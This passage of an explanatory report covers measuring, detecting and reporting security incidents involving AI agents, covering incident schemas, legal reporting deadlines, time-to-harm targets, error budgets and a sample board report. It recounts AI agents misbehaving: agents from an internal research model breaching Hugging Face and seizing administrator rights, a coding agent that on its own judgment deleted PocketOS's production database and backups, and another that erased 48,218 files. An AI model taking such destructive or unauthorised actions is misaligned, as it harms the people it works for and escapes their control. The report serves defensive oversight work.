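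A pooled average can also let one contributor work out another's figures. Suppose two companies pool 12 credential thefts with a mean dwell time of 100 hours, or 1,200 hours in total. One company knows that its own eight thefts averaged 30 hours, or 240 in total, so it can work out that the other's four took 960 hours, an average of 240 each. A pool should therefore publish figures only for incident classes with a minimum number of contributors, perhaps five. This may rule out most classes of agent incident for some years.

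Jack Nelson, security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, would be a good but imperfect reference point for disclosing agent incidents. One difficulty is that a CVE entry describes a flaw in a product many customers share, while an agent incident may depend as much on one customer's instructions and permissions as on the product. If a record omits those details, readers can learn little from it about other customers' agents.

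Common drills avoid case mix because every participant faces the same events, but they need many events. Suppose X detects 54 of 60 planted events and Y detects 48. The difference is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points, so Y might be better than X.

Comparing the results event by event is more sensitive. Suppose both organisations detect the same 47 events, both miss another five, X alone detects seven and Y alone detects one. Only the eight events that one organisation detected and the other missed distinguish them. If X and Y were equally good, each of the eight would be equally likely to favour either, and a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time. This is decent evidence that X is better, but not proof. The organiser should publish only these counts, because attackers could learn from a list of the events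 Y missed which methods work there.

An auditor can check things that have to be taken on trust under the other routes. For instance, they might draw 30 incident records at random, use the logs to date the first unauthorised action in each without seeing the company's date, and then compare the two dates. If the auditor's date is earlier in nine cases, the company has been reporting dwell times that are too short. The auditor can also read a sample of alerts that staff dismissed as false, and may find incidents that no shared record would contain.

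Audits are expensive, though. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents used free model access worth about $400,000 and covered only part of one incident. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish their agents' traces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. That would let anyone do an auditor's work, but raw traces contain passwords and customer data, and somebody would have to decide what to remove.

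Drills are probably a better way to compare speed than shared records or audits. Shared records are still needed to choose realistic events and a sensible common mix of them, and a small audit can confirm that participants recorded their results by the same rules.

### What the existing formats standardise

VERIS covers much of what a shared incident record needs, including how the victim discovered the incident and the victim's size and industry. *vcdb-merged.json*, the schema behind VERIS's public incident database, also has a field for whether each case is confirmed, suspected, a near miss or a false positive. The rates in surveys of agent incidents would have been much easier to compare if the surveys had kept those categories apart.

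Its timing fields are less reliable. The schema times containment from discovery, but the VERIS documentation times it from the initial compromise. The containment field for the purchasing-agent incident would therefore read 40 minutes under the schema and nearly 20 hours under the documentation. The documentation also gives conflicting advice about units. One passage recommends days over months because days are more precise, and another recommends entering 10.25 months instead of 312 days. An analyst who selects incidents recorded in months or years would miss one entered as 312 days, so it is safest to convert all durations to hours first.

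Two gaps in VERIS matter particularly for agents. It has no milestone for the first alert, so nobody can calculate time to first alert from it. It also describes hacking as things a person does at a keyboard and malware as things a program does. An AI agent is a program that types commands, so two organisations could easily file the same break-in under different headings. VERIS also doesn't record the order of actions, although its maintainers have considered adding this in version 2.0.

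STIX, a format for exchanging information about threats, uses timestamps instead of time spans. An older version has separate timestamps for the initial compromise, the first theft of data and the discovery, and strongly recommends including the time zone. Timestamps are more flexible, but they reveal more about the victim.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) standardises individual log entries and alerts so that tools from different vendors can read them. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added fields for AI activity, including the model and the number of tokens it processed. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an unofficial listing of a later draft, includes separate record types for alerts and for the opening, updating and closing of incidents. An organisation could use these records to find the times of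 the first alert and of recognition. In the same listing, "agent" means a monitoring sensor on a computer, so a search for agents in OCSF data will find these sensors, not AI agents.

OCSF does not guarantee that two logs contain the same information. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* shows how to record an AI agent's tool calls in OCSF. Its examples put the call's arguments and the agent's stated reasoning in a section called "unmapped", which holds data without a standard field, so two companies could both follow OCSF while only one records the arguments. The examples also list the agent as the user and don't name the person it works for.

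### What official guidance leaves open

NIST's measurement guide defines some common terms, but not always the way security teams use them. Schroeder and colleagues describe mean time to detect as the average time a problem exists before someone finds it. By that definition, the payroll agent's detection time arguably starts when it received improper access, ten weeks before its first unauthorised action.

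"False-positive rate" can mean the proportion of positive reports that are wrong, but most evaluations of detectors use it for the share of harmless activity that a detector flags. The detector that produced 18 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day has a false-positive rate of 98% by the first definition and 0.5% by the second. A buyer comparing two products needs to know which definition each vendor used.

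Comparisons between drills can mislead. Schroeder and colleagues point out in the guide that a badly designed phishing test can produce a better success rate while giving less information about how well staff would recognise a real attack. They also consider data suspect if it comes from an incident database that only a few parts of an organisation report to.

Under NIST's incident response guide, by Nelson and colleagues, each organisation writes its own criteria for declaring an incident. This is sensible for running a response team, but two organisations with identical evidence may recognise an incident at different times. One may declare an incident when an agent reads a forbidden file, and the other only when the file leaves the network.

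Newer US work on agents addresses parts of the problem. NIST's draft on agent identity could make it easier to date the first unauthorised action. The "control incident" category in October's voluntary practices would give organisations at least one common class of incident to use when adjusting for case mix. Neither document gives a formula for dwell time or logging coverage.

### Legal reporting clocks

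Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, which run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or from a later legal decision. A company can therefore meet these deadlines even if it was slow to detect the incident.

| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident |
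| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, with no fixed starting point for a count of days | "Without undue delay" |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Essential and important organisations in sectors such as energy and health | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
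| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that file these reports with the US securities regulator | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Four business days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier AI models | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The entries for the EU's cybersecurity directive (NIS2) and the US rule follow the texts adopted in 2022 and 2023, respectively. The US rule also requires a company that discovers an incident to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material.

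The start date of Article 73 is the hardest to establish. Latham & Watkins explain that providers report to national market surveillance authorities, and Jones Walker give the range of deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

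Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that provisions without a new date apply from 2 August 2026. The reporting duty has therefore formally begun. But the delayed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether any provider has to report under Article 73 yet.

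Reports will also go to more than one authority. Orrick explains that the EU's AI Office will receive them when the same company makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Counting only reports to national authorities will miss these.

Article 55 has a gap relevant to the July intrusion. Its duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, and OpenAI says the main model behind the attack was an internal research model it never released. California's reporting form, by contrast, includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The incident must still be serious enough to qualify, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives loss of control and malicious misuse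 as examples.

These clocks give little information about detection. Suppose, for example, that an attacker starts misusing a company's agent on 2 March 2026. The company recognises the incident on 1 June and decides on 10 June that it is material. If all of these rules applied, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Report | Latest date |
|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | 2 June |
| NIS2 notification | 4 June |
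| AI Act, Article 73, with the longest deadline | 16 June |
| SB 53, with no imminent danger | 16 June |
| US securities rule | 16 June |

Slow detection never makes a report late under these rules, so the company can meet every deadline with a dwell time of 91 days. If it had recognised the incident on 3 March and taken just as long over each later step, every date would be 90 days earlier and its compliance record would be the same.

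Agent Liability EU, a guide to the Act, argues that a provider can become "aware" of a serious incident before it has formally confirmed one or worked out the cause. The reporting period might then start when someone reads a worrying alert, days before an analyst reaches a conclusion. Because the date of legal awareness may differ from the date of recognition, an organisation should record it in a separate field and not use it as the end of dwell time.

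Secondary accounts are sometimes imprecise about when a reporting deadline starts. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, whereas the text of the law on CounselStack sets it at 15 days from discovery. If an incident went unnoticed for 70 days, the report would already be 55 days late under the first version when the incident was discovered.

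The same text requires California's form to ask for the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Officials could still estimate how long discovery took. For example, a developer might report an incident on 20 May that happened 80 days earlier, on 1 March. If the developer met the 15-day deadline, it must have discovered the incident between 65 and 80 days after it happened.

Outsiders can't do this calculation, because the reports are exempt from public records requests. The state can share them with legislators and the governor, but even those copies may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the state must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. It could include a range of discovery times for each class of incident, but with so few frontier developers, many classes may have too few reports to keep the companies anonymous.

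## Setting targets and reporting the results

How soon a company ought to recognise an incident depends on how fast the agent could do harm. A dwell time of an hour may be fine for an agent that reads files slowly, but it is far too long for one that can delete a database in seconds. Legal deadlines give no guidance on this target.

### Time to harm

The basic rule is that protection has to last longer than detection and reaction together, or P > D + R. The security writer Winn Schwartau illustrates it with a jewellery shop. If the alarm takes one second to go off and the robbers expect the police to arrive two minutes later, the shop window has to withstand more than 121 seconds of hammering. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, trace the idea to 1999 and define protection time as the time an attacker needs to carry out the attack.

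For an agent, the equivalent is the time to harm, H. It runs from the first unauthorised action to the first damage that the organisation can't accept or undo. An alert can prevent that damage only if

(A − F) + (C − A) < H

The first term is the time to first alert, and the second is the time from alert to containment. An alert is therefore useful only if it comes by H minus the second term.

Suppose an agent could misuse its access to read 100 customer records a minute, and the company decides it must stop the agent before it reads 10,000. H is then 100 minutes. If containment takes 40 minutes after an alert, the alert has to fire within 60 minutes. The end-of-session detector described earlier can take 65 minutes, which is too slow, but reviewing open sessions every ten minutes would be fast enough.

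The 40 minutes should be based on a slow response time, such as the 90th percentile, because half of all responses take longer than the median. The data should also include responses to alerts raised at night. In the purchasing-agent example, containment came 19 hours after the alert, mostly because nobody acted on the alert until morning.

Organisations have to estimate H themselves, because there is little published data. Farhang and Grossklags searched the public VERIS database and found 1,795 incidents of hacking or malware. Only five had an exact time from break-in to data theft, and those times ranged from two days to two months. An organisation can get a better figure by running a script under the agent's account in a test copy of its systems and timing how long it takes to export the customer table.

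### How fast harm happens

The median handoff time between intruder groups in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 22 seconds. According to Kutscher, it is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. A handoff isn't damage in itself, but security teams used to have hours to respond to a minor malware alert before a more dangerous group took over, and Kutscher advises treating such alerts as urgent.

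CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to others, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Nicole (2026) quotes a CrowdStrike executive on an attacker's AI agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. That is about seven times the hourly rate of recovered actions in the Hugging Face intrusion. CrowdStrike sells fast detection, and most of these figures come from record cases, so they are poor guides to a typical intrusion, but they show that a target of several hours is too slow for some attacks.

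An agent's own mistakes can be even faster. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), the agent hit a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data. One request to the cloud provider, Railway, removed the database and its backups. Railway later recovered the data, but OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

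In a second case, a developer reported that an agent had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the agent was clearing a test folder and followed links from it to the real files. It also destroyed the local version history, so the developer had nothing to restore from. The agent then reported the damage itself. An incident like this can have a dwell time of minutes and still end in a total loss.

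Permissions can change just as quickly. tl;dr sec notes that at Hugging Face, the agents spent up to 13 hours gaining administrator rights on several groups of servers. A badly configured internal service then gave them the same rights everywhere in one second.

### When no alert can be fast enough

The table applies the rule to a hypothetical company whose alerts fire within 10 minutes and whose staff contain an incident 40 minutes after that, for a total of up to 50 minutes.

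| Class of action | What counts as harm | Time to harm | Can an alert prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | The agent has read 10,000 records | 100 minutes | Yes |
| Sending data out | One customer file reaches an outside address | Seconds | No |
| Deleting, without undo | The database is gone | 9 seconds | No |
| Deleting, with a 48-hour undo | The undo period ends | 48 hours | Yes |
| Paying | The bank sends the day's payments at 17:00 | Depends on the time of day | Only for payments entered before 16:10 |
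| Changing permissions | The agent becomes an administrator | 1 second | No |

The first row assumes that the agent can't send out what it reads. If it can, the company should use the time to harm for sending.

Automatic containment can still come too late to prevent damage. A live check that suspends the agent 70 seconds after a bad call is much faster than a person, but the PocketOS deletion would have finished a minute before the suspension. For actions this fast, the company has to check the call before it runs, make its effects reversible, or remove the agent's ability to make the call.

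Making actions reversible works well for deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API carried them out immediately. The agent used the API with an access token it had found on the user's machine, which had rights to the whole account. Railway has since added the same delay to the API, which raises the time to harm from nine seconds to 48 hours, as long as no other route bypasses the delay.

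An undo period is useful only if someone recognises the incident before the period ends. The ten dwell times listed earlier ran from 1 to 2,400 hours, and eight were under 48 hours. An undo period of 30 days would cover nine of the ten.

Sending data out and changing permissions both need a check beforehand, because nobody can recall a leaked file, and removing an agent's new rights doesn't undo what it did with them. For payments, a spending limit may be enough. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute, so it would have hit a $500 limit within about 36 seconds, before anyone could have read an alert.

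### Service-level targets and error budgets

General-purpose targets don't account for these differences. *SecSRE* (Muppuri and Agarwal, 2025) suggests detecting critical attacks within five minutes, mitigating incidents within 30 minutes and keeping critical controls running 99.9% of the time. Five minutes is too slow for a deletion that takes effect instantly, and stricter than necessary for one that can be undone for 48 hours. A control that runs 99.9% of the time can still be down for about 40 minutes every four weeks. If that control is a check before deletion, the agent must be unable to delete anything while the check is down.

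The method behind such targets, which comes from engineers who keep websites running, is still useful. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends measuring a service by the number of good events divided by all events, and setting a target below 100%, because each further improvement costs more and users notice it less. The gap between the target and 100% is the error budget, the amount of failure the organisation will tolerate. For delays, Google suggests several thresholds, so an organisation might require alerts for 90% of planted events within 10 minutes and for 99% within an hour.

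Suppose a company's agents make 2 million tool calls in four weeks and its target for logging coverage is 98%. Its error budget is 40,000 calls without a complete record.

| Cause | Calls without a complete record | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered gaps | 9,000 | 22.5% |
| An update that stopped logging on some laptops | 24,000 | 60% |
| A new agent launched without logging | 12,000 | 30% |
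| Total | 45,000 | 112.5% |

Coverage is 97.75%, just below the 98% target. The company needs to decide in advance what to do when it misses the target. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) requires a team that exceeds its error budget to stop all releases except urgent and security fixes until the service is back within its target. It also requires a written review, with at least one top-priority repair, after any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. The company could stop launching agents and connecting new tools until coverage over the previous four weeks returns to 98%, and review both the update and the launch.

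This scheme needs some changes for security. A budget of 40,000 calls might be enough to hide everything the payments agent does, so agents that can do serious harm need a separate, stricter target. A company that finds an unknown agent should add its calls to the total, but if the discovery immediately stops every launch, people will be reluctant to look for others. The company could report those calls at once but wait four weeks before counting them against the budget. Thurgood's policy likewise states that it isn't meant as a punishment.

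Error budgets work for logging because there are millions of calls, but they work badly for real incidents because there are so few. With 12 incidents a year, a target of recognising 95% within an hour allows 0.6 late ones. Planted events provide a larger sample. Muppuri and Agarwal also propose a "breach budget" for acceptable security risk, but counting breaches against it would be a mistake because one leak can do more damage than a thousand others.

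### How people game the measures

An article from USENIX, a computing association, warns of "reliability theater", in which leaders impose targets and teams look at the graphs only before presenting them. It adds that people can start treating a measure as the goal without bad intent. Reports should therefore pair each of the four measures with another that would reveal when this is happening.

| Measure | Way to improve it without improving security | What exposes this |
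|---|---|---|
| Logging coverage | Take unlogged agents off the list | Calls from unlisted agents in the logs of receiving services |
| Time to first alert | Alert on everything | Share of alerts that are real, and time to recognition |
| Dwell time and time to containment | Dismiss slow cases as false alarms, or close incidents early | Re-examined dismissals, and reopened incidents |
| Alert explainability | Attach long, generic explanations | Decision time, and a matching test |

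Removing unlogged agents from the list can raise coverage substantially, even though the company logs no more than before. If the logs hold 800,000 of a million calls, coverage is 80%. Removing ten unlogged agents that make 150,000 of the million calls raises it to 94%. The databases and mail servers still record those 150,000 calls.

Alerting on everything removes almost all the delay before the first alert, but it buries the true alerts, so time to recognition rises.

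If staff close an incident before it is contained, the recorded containment time will be too short. For example, a planted job may still be running every hour. Reviewers can find these cases by looking at reopened incidents, unless staff created a new record instead of reopening the old one. Reviewers should therefore also look for new incidents that share an account or machine with a recently closed one.

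Generic explanations are harder to spot, because one that lists every possible cause and recommends revoking credentials will often include the right answer. In a matching test, reviewers try to pair ten alerts of the same type with their ten shuffled explanations. Random guessing gives one correct pair on average. If reviewers do little better, the explanations contain almost nothing specific to each alert.

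### A sample report

An invented company's one-page report for July to September 2026 might read as follows.

The figures cover incidents known by 31 October and 140 known agents, which made 6 million tool calls. Eighteen incidents began in the quarter, and outsiders found four of them. The company also planted 60 events, all of kinds where an alert can prevent the harm. The ranges are roughly 95% confidence intervals and account only for random variation.

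| Measure | Result (range) | Target | Previous quarter | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted events with an alert in time | 51 of 60, or 85% (74–92%) | 90% | 80% | 3% of all alerts were real |
| Planted events contained before harm | 45 of 60, or 75% (63–84%) | 90% | 72% | 2 of 18 real incidents reopened |
| Median dwell time | 6 hours (2–31 hours); longest 41 days | 8 hours | 9 hours, first reported as 4 | 1 incident among 100 re-examined dismissals |
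| Logging coverage, known agents | 91% (88–93%) | 95% | 89%, first reported as 96% | 210,000 calls from unlisted agents |
| Alerts that answered all six questions | 22 of 50, or 44% (31–58%) | None yet | Not measured | 6 of 10 explanations matched |

*Changes.* Since 1 July, a log record counts as complete only if it includes the tool's arguments. Under the old rule, coverage this quarter would be 97%. We have revised the previous quarter's median dwell time from 4 to 9 hours because we found three more incidents.

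The company has not measured agents that contractors run on their own computers, or what its sales assistant does inside the vendor's cloud. It planted no events at weekends, and it has not tested whether explanations lead analysts to better decisions.

Nine agents can still send files to outside addresses without a prior check. A decision is needed on whether to require the check, which would delay each message by about ten seconds.

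### How to question it

A board member should start with the nine agents, because no improvement in the table's figures would stop them from leaking a file. If the security team can't say which actions happen too fast for an alert to help, it probably chose its targets without working out the time to harm.

The alert figure of 85% may or may not have missed its target, because its range includes 90%, and the rise from 80% could be luck. Narrowing the range to five points either way would take about 200 planted events. The containment figure did miss its target, which is above even the top of its range, 84%. In six events the response did not come in time despite a timely alert, so the board should ask who was on duty before paying for another detector.

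The median dwell time meets its target for now. Its range runs from the fifth to the fourteenth of the 18 dwell times, ranked by length, and extends well past 8 hours. The previous quarter's figure more than doubled after publication, and this quarter's may too. A board member could also ask to see the record of the 41-day incident, including who found it and what the agent did during those 41 days.

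Logging coverage needs a second calculation that includes unlisted agents. If the company logged none of their 210,000 calls, its coverage of all the calls it knows about is 88%, and undiscovered agents would lower it further. The board should also ask whether anyone's bonus depends on the 91%. If a future report contains no incidents, the board should first ask how many planted events the company detected.

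An auditor can test some of this directly by having an agent perform a harmless task, then asking the security team for the record of each call and the name of the person who requested it. They can also take the kind of token developers keep on their laptops and try to delete a database in a test copy of the system, through both the API and the dashboard. If either route deletes it immediately, the company can't count on an undo period for that action, and a response target that assumes one is wrong.
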